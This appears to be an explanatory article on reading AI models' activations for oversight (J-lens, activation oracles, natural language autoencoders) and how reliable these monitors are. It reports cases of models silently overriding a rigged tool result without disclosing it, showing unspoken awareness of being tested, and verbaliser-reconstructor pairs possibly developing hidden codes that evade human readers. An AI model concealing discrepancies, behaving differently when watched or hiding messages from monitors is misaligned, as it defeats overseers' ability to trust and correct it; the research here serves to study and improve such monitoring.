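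The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token across a range of layers, leaving in place those for words the model was about to output. Even with the widest range of layers, the model could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell almost to zero. Its performance on maths problems fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that when the model writes the steps down, it doesn't have to carry them in the J-space. If so, the J-lens may be most informative about reasoning that a chain of thought leaves out.

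### What a list of words leaves out

An overseer can't conclude that a model lacks a piece of information just because the J-lens doesn't show it. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. Yet numbers appeared in the J-lens readings only when the researchers asked for the length of a line or for something that depended on it. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a harmful behaviour might also become so well practised that it no longer passes through the J-space.

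The basic J-lens is also limited by its vocabulary. It has one direction per token, so a concept without a single-token name appears in pieces or may not appear clearly at all. For example, "prompt injection", which means hiding instructions to the model in material it reads, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to realise that they belong together. The method also produces noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and even in the middle layers some lists make no sense to the researchers.

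Even a clear list of words doesn't show how they relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" are easy to connect because only one relation between them makes sense. But suppose the J-lens gave Ana the words "account", "different" and "file" for the suspicious invoice. They might mean that the account number differs from the one on file, that the file lists a different type of account, or that the agent needs to open a different file. She would need a sentence to know which meaning is correct.

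### Is the J-space a workspace?

Gurnee and colleagues interpret their results through global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness from neuroscience. According to this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and people become conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that all these processes can read. They argue that the J-space plays a similar functional role in language models, and take no position on whether the models have experiences.

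Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on its research in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, welcomed the parallel but listed several differences. In the brain, information enters the workspace abruptly and loops of activity then sustain it, whereas activations in a standard language model pass through the layers only once. The J-space also seemed too large, since it holds 25 concepts and most estimates put human working memory at three or four items.

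Gurnee and colleagues ran further tests, partly in response to these questions. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them appeared in the J-lens readings at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. The 25 active directions therefore often represent several aspects of one idea. When the researchers gave the model a blend of two country names, the early layers represented the mixture, while the middle layers represented only one of the two countries. Dehaene and Naccache accepted that these results suggest a limited capacity, but considered it unclear whether the limits resemble human ones.

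Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, distinguished three claims that the word "workspace" can conflate. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms controlling what enters it and how it affects the rest of the model. The strongest is that the stream has the full structure described by global workspace theory. They found strong evidence for the first claim but were not fully convinced of the second. They noted that the J-lens selects directions by their effect on the output, so one would expect it to find influential directions even if each has its effect in a different way.

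Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, took no strong position on the comparison with the brain. He replicated the core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, whereas the original experiments used only Anthropic's own models. Nanda was persuaded that models store intermediate results in something like a working memory and that the J-lens gives useful access to it. But he expected the J-lens to miss important things and raise many false alarms, and saw it mainly as a way to generate hypotheses.

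The weakest of the three claims is enough to make a J-lens reading worth an overseer's attention. The stronger claims matter when a word is missing from the reading. The absence of "fraud", for example, would be reassuring only if all of the model's deliberate reasoning passed through one stream and the J-lens captured that stream completely. Neither condition has been established, so the absence means little.

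### How can a language model read an activation?

Researchers can feed an activation to a language model in place of a token's embedding, the list of numbers with which the model first represents that token. They write a prompt with a placeholder token, such as "Here is the vector: [placeholder]. Please explain it." They then replace the placeholder's embedding with an activation from the target model, usually rescaled. The reading model processes the prompt and writes an answer as usual.

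Untrained models can sometimes do this to a limited extent, but an activation from a middle layer is very different from the embeddings they have learned to read. Training on examples with known answers works much better. *LatentQA*, by Pan and colleagues, obtains those answers by giving the target model an instruction that determines how it will behave. In one training example, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) reproduce in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, a user tells an assistant to construct a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics in its next response. The researchers save activations from this conversation and give them to the reading model with the question "In what ways does the assistant engage the user through its responses?" They know from the instruction that the answer should mention paradoxes and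 quantum mechanics, and they train the reading model to produce that answer.

Karvonen and colleagues call readers of this kind activation oracles. They found that an oracle answers questions better if it is first trained on a simpler task that needs no labels, such as reconstructing the text around the token an activation came from. An overseer can then ask the trained oracle about whatever interests her. For example, Ana could ask, "Does the account number match the one on file?"

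But the training data cover only properties that researchers could establish in advance, and the oracle has to generalise from these to the questions an overseer cares about. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles on the LatentQA data and found that simple rewordings of a question could shift their scores by about 10% in either direction. An oracle can also base its answer on the question alone, so one with no information about Ana's invoice could still produce a plausible answer about the account number.

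The choice of reader model also matters. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (November 2025), Li, Guo and colleagues trained models to describe internal features, the causal structure of activations and the influence of particular input tokens, using results from existing interpretability methods as the correct answers. A model generally explained its own internals better than another model did, even when the other model was considerably more capable. This suggests that a reader should start as a copy of the target model rather than as the strongest model available.

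### Natural language autoencoders

Activation oracles need questions with known answers, but a natural language autoencoder (NLA) does not, because it tests a description by trying to rebuild the activation from it. An NLA works on the same principle as a sparse autoencoder, except that the intermediate step is text rather than a list of feature strengths.

An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the target model. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a token's embedding and writes an explanation, typically four or five short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, has the same layers as the target model up to the one the activation came from. It receives only the explanation and applies a learned linear transformation to its own activation at the last token to estimate the original activation.

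Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the pair to minimise

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation, scaled to a length of one, and ĥ is the reconstruction. To make the results easier to interpret, they report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average of all the activations. A reconstructor that always returned this average, whatever the explanation, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

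Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each lies at a squared distance of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 from it. The verbaliser describes the first as "The account number differs from the one on file" and the second as "The supplier is familiar". From these sentences, the reconstructor produces (0.9, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.8). The squared errors are

first activation: 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10

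second activation: 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.20

The loss is their average, 0.15, so the FVE is 1 − 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.7. This means the text carried enough information for the reconstructor to remove 70% of the error it would have made by always returning the average. It does not mean that 70% of the statements in the explanations are true.

### How the pair learns

Training the two copies together from scratch fails, because the verbaliser initially writes nonsense and the reconstructor has nothing to learn from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both on text summaries, a stage called a warm start. They cut off passages at random points and save the target model's activation at the last token of each. Claude Opus 4.5 then reads each passage and describes the four or five features that would be most important to a language model for predicting what comes next. The verbaliser is trained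 to turn the activations into these descriptions, and the reconstructor is trained to do the reverse. After this stage, the FVE is usually between 0.3 and 0.4.

The summaries come from a model that saw the text but not the activation, so they are only guesses about what the activation contains. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The style of the summaries, with short paragraphs and topic headings, persists through the rest of training.

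The second stage lets the pair improve on these guesses. The reconstructor can learn by ordinary regression, since the researchers know which activation it should have produced. The verbaliser is harder to train because nobody knows the ideal explanation, and the reconstruction error can't be traced back smoothly through a choice of words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out different outputs and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. In the versions they trained on open models, each step works as follows:

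1. The verbaliser writes several explanations of the same activation.
2. The reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each one.
3. Each explanation receives a reward that is higher when the squared error is lower.
4. Training makes the verbaliser more likely to write explanations that scored better than others in the group.
5. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to rebuild the activation more accurately from these explanations.

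For example, if two explanations of the activation (1, 0) led to errors of 0.10 and 0.30, the verbaliser would become more likely to write explanations like the first. A penalty for drifting too far from its earlier way of writing helps keep the text readable.

The FVE rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain takes more steps than the last. The finished NLAs reached an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8. The verbaliser could in theory do well by copying out the original text, and it sometimes quotes phrases. But its explanations are under 500 tokens, and the researchers trained it on activations from longer texts, so it can't copy everything.

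Better reconstruction also made the explanations more informative about properties the researchers knew in advance, though some gains were small. On a classification test, the Opus 4.6 NLA's accuracy rose from 83% to 86% during reinforcement learning, so most of that ability was already there after the warm start. The researchers note that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all of these tests, so the tests don't show that an NLA reveals anything a careful reader of the conversation would miss. The individual cases are better evidence of whether it does.

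### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

Earlier research had found that a Claude model chooses a rhyme before it writes the line that ends with it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it normally continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They applied the NLA to the line break after the first line, before the model had written any of the second. The explanation described a playful children's verse and repeatedly mentioned a rabbit as the likely ending. It also contained lines of verse that were not in the prompt, an example of the confabulation that NLAs often produce.

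The word "rabbit" in the explanation might have reflected a plan, or the verbaliser might simply have guessed that a poem about a carrot would feature one. To find out whether the explanation described something the model was using, the researchers edited it. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran both versions through the reconstructor. Subtracting one reconstructed activation from the other gave a direction from the rabbit version to the mouse version:

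Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original)

They added this direction to the target model's activation at the line break and let it finish the poem:

new h = h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the size of the push relative to the length of the activation. When α was 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One version read, "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

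This worked only about half the time. Some attempts produced odd phrases such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", so the edit did not give the model a fully coherent new plan. Replacing the activation with the reconstructed mouse version had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked consistently on an older model, Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. In Opus 4.6, the plan may be most important at another layer or spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction may be too imprecise.

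The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the push may have succeeded just by making that word more likely, without changing any plan. A second experiment avoided this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt included a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA explanation and used the difference to steer the activation at one token of the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it in a random direction, even though the edit did not promote any particular number. But the behaviour itself was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

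The J-lens provides separate evidence that models plan rhymes. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night", and the lens listed "fight" before the model wrote the second line. When they swapped the directions for "fight" and "light", the second line's ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light". The change began one word before the rhyme, which would be hard to explain if the swap had only made the word "light" more likely.

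### The tool that returned 492

Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic's investigators noticed that it sometimes ignored surprising results from its tools. In one test, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem using a tool that runs code. The correct answer was 491, but the investigators had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the tool's different result.

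The conversation alone doesn't show why the model answered 491 instead of giving the tool's result. The model may have overlooked the tool's output, trusted its own calculation more, or tried to conceal the discrepancy, which would worry an overseer most. According to the NLA explanations, the model had already worked out 491 before it called the tool and returned to this answer when writing its reply. The explanations also mentioned deception and an incorrect result, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch rather than planned to deceive anyone.

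They checked this account with an attribution graph, which traces the influence of individual features. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the original problem, before any tool call. A feature for numbers ending in 92 was active at the tool's output. The model drew on both the early result and the tool's output when it wrote its answer, but the early result had the stronger influence.

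The graph strongly supports the explanation's account of where the answer came from, and it rules out the possibility that the model had overlooked the tool's output. But it gives evidence only about the two competing numbers, not about the model's intentions. The conclusion that the model had not planned to deceive is based on where mentions of deception did and did not appear in the NLA's output.

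This judgment would be harder to make from single words, such as those the J-lens lists. Gurnee and colleagues describe a case from the same pre-release audit in which the model silently replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value. The lens listed "hiding" as the model called the tool, before anything had been returned, and "secret" just after the wrong output appeared. The researchers think "hiding" reflected the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. An overseer who saw only the two words might conclude instead that the model was deceiving the user.

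### Choosing between the methods

The methods differ in how much they can express, what researchers must supply and how much computation they need.

| Method | What the reader gets | What researchers must supply | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Ranked list of single tokens, most reliable in late layers | Only the target model | One matrix multiplication per reading |
| J-lens | Ranked list of single tokens, usable from about a third of the way through the model | A sample of ordinary text | Computing one matrix per layer, then two multiplications per reading |
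| Activation oracle | Answers to chosen questions | Activations paired with questions and known answers | Training one language model, then generating an answer to each question |
| NLA | Several paragraphs of unprompted description | Ordinary text, plus machine-written summaries for the warm start | Training two language models, then generating about 500 tokens per activation |

An activation oracle suits an overseer who knows what to ask, while an NLA can reveal something she would not have thought to ask about. Early versions of Opus 4.6, for example, sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. NLA explanations mentioned Russian well before the model switched languages, which led investigators to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it hard to imagine a question that would have led them to that data. They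 also give more weight to unprompted statements, because the verbaliser is given no question that could hint at the expected answer.

The verbaliser is still a complete language model, so it can add inferences that the activation doesn't contain. A J-lens reading comes from a fixed calculation, which leaves much less room for invention, but the reader has to work out how the words are connected. Neither method shows how the model computes anything, so the researchers needed an attribution graph to trace the competition between 491 and 492.

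The J-lens takes far less compute to create than an NLA. Nanda reports that it seems to work well even when researchers compute it from just ten prompts of 128 tokens each, which he considers feasible for the largest models. The reinforcement learning stage of an NLA for Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Using the NLA also takes a lot of compute. At about 500 tokens per explanation, translating every token of a 10,000-token transcript produces some five million tokens of text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider much longer transcripts impractical.

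Investigators who use an NLA on long transcripts therefore have to decide which tokens to translate. If they choose badly, they may get an accurate description of the wrong activation, as Ana did when her tool read the supplier's name instead of the account number. The J-lens needs so little compute that investigators can apply it to every token, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest using it to flag transcripts for closer review.

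## Can the translations be trusted?

Ana can check a tool's claim that the account number differs from the one on file by comparing the two numbers. She has nothing to check if the claim is that the agent had decided to pay before it processed the number. Researchers who evaluate these tools have the same problem, because nobody has a correct description of any activation. They can check an explanation against the text the target model was processing, or measure how well the activation can be reconstructed from the explanation. They then have to infer from this indirect evidence whether a statement about the model's plans or beliefs is true.

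### Why people can't supply the right answers

Suppose a company trains an activation oracle on thousands of old invoices. Clerks have marked each one as genuine or forged, and the oracle earns a reward for giving the same answer. It could learn either to report what the payment agent represents about the invoice or to predict what a clerk would conclude. The two strategies earn the same reward as long as the clerks and the agent are both right.

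An oracle that reports what the agent's activations represent and one that reports what people would believe give different answers when a forgery fools the clerk but the activations still represent it as a forgery. Training doesn't reward the oracle for reporting such a forgery, because the clerk marked the invoice as genuine and the faithful answer would count as a mistake. An oracle trained on answers that people can check may therefore learn to report what people would believe. It would then fail when an overseer most needs it, because the agent's activations represent something she has missed. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named this problem *eliciting latent knowledge* in 2021.

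An NLA learns without answers from people, but anyone checking whether its explanations are true also lacks answers to compare them with. Denamganaï (2026) writes in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, a draft dated 22 October, that an experiment that labels an explanation of an activation as true or false must either solve this problem or assume it away. The draft separates three kinds of claim. "The invoice gives a new account number" is about the input, "The agent represents the two numbers as different" is about what the activation holds, and "The agent will recommend payment whatever the number is" is about the model's whole computation. Reading the invoice settles only the first claim, so most tests of accuracy cover claims about the input.

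### How often are NLA explanations wrong about the text?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, split each explanation into claims and check them against the text. A substantial share of the claims were false, but the false ones usually fit the text's topic. When the text was about Korean historical records, for example, an explanation named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names, quotations and other details.

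The researchers also compared the explanations of the last ten tokens of each text. Claims that appeared in several of these explanations were more likely to be true, so the researchers recommend reading NLA explanations for themes and repeated statements. Both rules of thumb are based on claims about the input, and it is unknown whether they hold for claims about a model's intentions. The same verbaliser also produces all ten explanations, so it could repeat the same mistake in each.

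The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although one might expect it to fall because a false claim should make the activation harder to rebuild. The team deleted claims one at a time and measured the reconstruction error. Deleting true claims increased the error more on average than deleting false ones, but the pattern was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training procedure on three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The share of claims that the source text contradicted or did not support rose as reconstruction improved. They also tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models and found that more than 75% of each one's claims were contradicted or unsupported. For the smallest target model, Qwen2.5-7B,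 the figure was 92.6%.

The two results may not conflict, because the teams studied different target models and used different judges. Lek and colleagues' measure is also strict. The word "rabbit" did not appear in the first line of the couplet about the carrot, so their judge would probably have marked it as unsupported, although steering experiments showed that the model's plan involved a rabbit. Some unsupported claims may therefore be true of the activation, but this can't account for most of the errors. For example, one source text said that Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then his last name as Scott Gellell, then his full name as Tracy Ellzell.

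That passage is also hard to read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that writing quality, too, declined steadily during training, which didn't surprise them because training doesn't reward good writing. Lek and colleagues found about two defects per explanation in the released NLAs, counting unclear sentences, contradictions and needless repetition.

The explanations contain real information despite their false claims and poor prose. A judge model that saw only an explanation picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time with every released NLA. A false detail can even help the reconstructor, which can use the name of a Korean chronicle to infer that the text is about Korean history, even if the chronicle doesn't appear there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' deletion test fits this account, since removing false claims related to the text harmed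 reconstruction more than removing unrelated ones.

### Telling activations apart and telling truth from falsehood

Denamganaï argues that the problem lies in the training objective. NLA training rewards only what Denamganaï calls identification, in which the reconstructor works out which activation an explanation came from. An overseer has to work out which of several accounts of one activation is true, a task Denamganaï calls discrimination. An explanation of Ana's invoice that mentions a familiar supplier, a purchase order and a changed account number identifies the activation well, but it would do so almost as well if it said that the account number had *not* changed.

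The experiment used one released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and conversations between real users and chatbots. People could not have judged enough explanations, so the experiment used the NLA's own reconstructor in place of a human overseer. The reconstructor converted each candidate explanation into an activation, and the candidate whose activation had the smallest angle to the real one was selected.

For each of 40 conversations, Denamganaï compared the NLA's explanation with eight explanations of other conversations. The right one won all 320 comparisons. Another language model then rewrote each explanation to make one claim false, for instance by changing "trademark" to "copyright", while keeping at least 96% of the wording. The original won against these altered versions 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points across 35 conversations. Guessing would give 50%, which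 lies inside the 95% confidence interval of 47.1% to 72.8%.

The angles show why. For two activations scaled to a length of one,

squared error = 2 − 2 × cos(angle between them)

The rebuilt activation was typically about 22 degrees from the real one, an error of roughly 0.146. Making one claim false added 0.06 degrees on average, raising the error by about half a percent. Replacing the explanation with one written for another conversation added almost 24 degrees, raising the error to about 0.61. A light rewording that kept every claim true added 1.78 degrees, so the reconstructor was far more sensitive to a change of wording than to a falsehood. Since the verbaliser's reward depends on this error, a single false detail barely lowers the reward.

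In July 2026, Michael Zhang and Alex Turner found further evidence that an NLA can reconstruct activations well without producing plausible explanations, in a study that Denamganaï summarises. They gave one NLA implausible summaries during the warm start and another normal ones. After training, the two reconstructed activations almost equally well, with an FVE of 0.68 and 0.70, but a judge model rated 7.6% of the normal NLA's claims as plausible and only 0.7% of the other's.

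The 60.2% figure needs more caution because it comes from one NLA and one token per conversation, in an unpublished draft by a single author. The reconstructor is also an odd substitute for a person. Denamganaï regards it as a generous one, because it was trained with the verbaliser and the comparison uses the real activation, which no overseer can read. But a person might notice an implausible claim that barely changes the angle. All the false claims were about the conversation, so the experiment didn't test claims about plans or intentions.

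Denamganaï also had to assume that the NLA's original explanation was true. Lek and colleagues found many unsupported claims in a released NLA for the same target model, which makes that assumption doubtful. Where the rewriter altered a claim that was already false, both versions were false, so some of the comparisons may have had no right answer. The measurement of 0.06 degrees doesn't depend on this assumption in the same way, and it is the stronger evidence that NLA training does little to correct individual details.

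### Could the two models share a hidden code?

The verbaliser and the reconstructor train together, and their reward doesn't require them to use words as people do. They could develop a private code, in which word order or an unusual synonym carries information that no human reader would notice. An overseer would then read a sensible paragraph whose real content was something else. This risk is one reason for the warm start. In early runs without it, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sometimes got garbled text even as the reconstruction score rose.

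To look for such a code, they altered finished explanations in ways that should preserve the meaning but destroy hidden signals. They paraphrased the text, shuffled its paragraphs and translated it into French. Each change lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Summarising an explanation or removing its contradictions lowered the score much more, but these changes also remove information, so the larger drops are weak evidence of a code.

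Denamganaï, who had expected to find a private dialect, ran a similar test on the Qwen NLA. A typical rewrite by an outside model moved the reconstruction only 2.1% of the way towards the one produced from another conversation's explanation. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2%, so word order matters, as it does in ordinary English. About one rewrite in twenty moved it more than 25% of the way, even though a judge model confirmed that the meaning had not changed. Reading these rewrites did not reveal what was different about them.

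So the NLAs tested so far seem to convey information mostly through the ordinary meaning of their words. But paraphrasing can't rule out every code. If a pair of models came to use an invented detail as a signal, a careful paraphrase would preserve both. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that enough further training would probably produce a hidden code, so developers would need to repeat these tests on each new NLA.

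### Does the reader need the activation at all?

An explanation can be true and plainly worded without giving an overseer any information about the target model. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2026) defines privileged information as information available from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs. If a reader without the activation can answer a test question just as well from the input text, a verbalization method's correct answer is not evidence that it reveals privileged information.

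They applied this standard to a common test in which the target model reads a text that mentions a country, such as the United States, and the reading model has to name the country's currency from the activations. With Llama 3.1 8B as both target and reader, a reader trained on LatentQA data averaged 64% across six kinds of question. The same model also averaged 64% when given only the text and the question, without activations, because it could answer from facts it had learned in training. With Ministral 8B, the text-only version did better, by 68% to 61%.

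Activations can also contain enough of the input for the reader to work this way without seeing the text. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to recover the original text from all the activations in one layer, then asked an ordinary language model to answer from the recovered text. The ordinary model matched the trained reader on most of the six kinds of question. A reader might do something similar internally, reconstructing the input and then answering from its own general knowledge.

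To separate the two models' knowledge, the researchers invented people with invented countries, foods and games, and trained only the target model on their biographies. The target learned the facts, but both reading methods they tested scored 0% on questions about them. The researchers then trained only the reader on the biographies. A faithful reader should have failed this time, because the target did not contain the facts, but the LatentQA reader gave the answers from the biographies 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. It apparently identified the names from the activations and supplied the facts from its own training.

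This is awkward for readers that start as copies of the target model, as NLAs do. A copy shares the target's knowledge, so a test can't easily show which of the two models an answer came from. Audrey Anurin, whose work Denamganaï also reviews, found that released NLAs largely summarise the input, and that one model's reconstructor could still use explanations written for another model. The NLA's perfect score at identifying conversations is no evidence against the summarising finding, because a good summary would be enough to tell 40 conversations apart.

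Li and colleagues tested small models and did not include NLAs or the newer activation oracles. In at least one experiment, activation oracles recovered information that was absent from the text, though not reliably. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) used target models that had each learned to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracles saw activations from a prompt such as "Hint me", which does not contain the word, and named the right word in 17% to 65% of trials, depending on the oracle. Random guessing among the 20 possible words would succeed 5% of the time.

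### How much can a monitor gain from activations?

Denamganaï turns the privileged-information objection into a general rule. A monitor that reads the transcript and other material can outperform one that reads only the transcript, but only on claims that the transcript alone can't settle but the two together can. The transcript of Ana's agent settles which account number was on the invoice, but it may not settle whether the agent noticed that the number had changed, if the agent never mentions it.

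A test made up entirely of claims in T can't show any benefit from activations, even if there is one. Denamganaï's own experiment has this flaw. It also lacks a control to check whether a monitor could easily pick the true explanation by reading the conversation.

Studies of lie detectors suggest that the gain is often small. Denamganaï reviews work by Avi Parrack and colleagues, who gave a monitor a deception probe's scores along with the transcript. The scores improved the monitor only weakly, and they made it worse on a dataset where the transcript already showed whether a statement was true. Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues compared detectors on seven kinds of lie and found that they failed most often when the transcript alone could not expose the lie, which is where reading activations could help most. These studies tested detectors that score a response as deceptive or honest, so a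 method that produces sentences might do better or worse.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to test claims that a model believes it is being evaluated, which the transcript may not show. They could not observe the belief, so they changed conditions that should strengthen or weaken it. They generated explanations for 50 tokens from each response and counted the transcript as "aware" if any explanation mentioned a test. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions were counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11.

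All of this fits the view that the NLA detects an unspoken belief, but a verbaliser that merely summarised the prompt would also mention tests less often when the prompt looked less like one. Steering gives better evidence. When the team added a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations, NLA-measured awareness rose on all six evaluations they tried, and it fell when they subtracted the direction. They still use the measure only to compare conditions, because a rate of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time.

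### Rewarding the verbaliser for more than the average

One proposed fix changes the NLA's reward. Lek and colleagues point out that ordinary reconstruction can fail to reward useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and an explanation correctly says that it is one of the first two. The reconstructor must still make a single guess. If it guesses (1, 0), the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. Without the explanation, the same guess gives errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2, so the explanation doesn't increase the reward even though it rules out half the possibilities.

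In general, the lowest average error that a guess of length one can achieve is

2 − 2 × ‖μ‖

where μ is the average of all the activations that fit the explanation. In the example, μ is (0, 0) with or without the explanation.

Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation, and has it remove the noise. For example, a noisy copy at (0.6, 0.6) is equally close to (1, 0) and (0, 1), so an explanation that rules out (0, 1) helps the reconstructor recover (1, 0). The verbaliser's reward is higher when its explanation makes the noise easier to remove, averaged over many noise levels.

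In tests on three open models, Flow-NLA explanations were about as informative as those from ordinary training, but fewer of their claims were contradicted or unsupported:

| Target model | Anthropic's released NLA | Ordinary training, rerun | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | not available | 81.3% | 72.8% |

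Flow-NLA explanations also had fewer writing defects. But even in the best result, the text did not support six in ten claims. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward still favours whatever helps to predict the activation, whether or not it is true. They used only automated judges, and caution that other differences between the runs may account for part of the improvement.

### Training oracles on better questions

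Activation oracles confabulate too. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues queried one of their oracles about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, the oracle produced a confident but unrelated explanation of why a brand name was memorable. Other oracle answers are too vague to disprove.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) attributes part of this to the LatentQA training data. Many of its questions ask for details of a prompt that the activations may not contain, so training on them rewards guessing. To replace these questions, the team had a language model split a target model's chain of thought in two and write a question about the second half. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first half but plausibly answerable from its activations. The team also trained the oracle on text the target model had written, gave it activations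 from five layers instead of one, and injected them more strongly.

The researchers measured the results with AObench, a set of tests they built for activation oracles. It scores hallucination and vagueness separately, and they tried to choose tasks that an oracle can't solve by reconstructing the surrounding text. On a scale where guessing scores 0, the full recipe raised the average from 0.244 to 0.435. The new questions produced the largest single gain. They also made the oracle's answers more specific, which at first led to more detectable hallucinations. As the researchers added the other changes, the score for avoiding hallucinations rose from 68.8% to 84.6%.

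Bauer and colleagues describe the oracle as substantially easier to use but only marginally more capable. They say it still hallucinates frequently, and that in many settings an overseer could learn the same thing by reading the chain of thought. But the activations did add information on one task, which was to explain why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. With activations from the last 50 tokens, even the original oracle scored 2.10 out of 5, more than the target model scored when it answered the same question from the full text. With only the last token's activation, the original oracle scored 1.26.

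### How sure is the oracle?

An overseer could tolerate frequent errors if each answer came with a reliable estimate of how likely it was to be right. Such estimates are *calibrated* if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways to obtain these estimates on the secret-word task, using four oracles.

Asking the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 was useless. One oracle, studying a model whose secret word was "blue", gave two different answers in two trials and claimed 100% confidence in both. That oracle's stated confidence was higher on average when its answer was wrong. A better method was to ask the same question 20 times with some randomness and use the share of matching answers as the confidence. This gave the correct answer 75% confidence and the wrong one 10%. With the amount of randomness tuned on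 five known secret words, this method produced the best-calibrated confidence for free-text answers. Rescaling the probability the oracle assigned to its own answer worked about as well and took only one generation, but it needed more examples with known answers.

When the researchers knew all 20 possible words, they could have the oracle score each one and take the highest-scoring word as the answer. This raised every oracle's accuracy, more than doubling it in some cases, and separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other method. It helped partly because oracles answering in free text put some of their probability on generic words such as "secret". An overseer with a short list of suspicions therefore has good reason to ask multiple-choice questions instead of open ones.

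Bauer and colleagues used agreement between samples as a filter on a similar task. Without the filter, the oracle's answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only cases in which at least eight of ten samples agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases remained, so an overseer would get no answer in the other four-fifths.

They also found that some oracles that appear uninformative are just badly calibrated. When asked whether a model's reasoning was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear, the original oracle was right 50% of the time because it nearly always answered "no". But its bias toward "no" was weaker in the sycophantic cases. Given one sycophantic and one ordinary case, picking the one with the weaker bias identified the sycophantic case 83% of the time.

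Calibration requires examples with known answers. Researchers have them here because they planted the secret words, but nobody can supply five verified examples of a model's real hidden intentions. Agreement among repeated answers also measures only consistency. If an oracle always fills a gap from its own knowledge, as Li and colleagues' readers apparently did, it will give the same wrong answer 20 times and look certain.

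### Testing against matched false accounts

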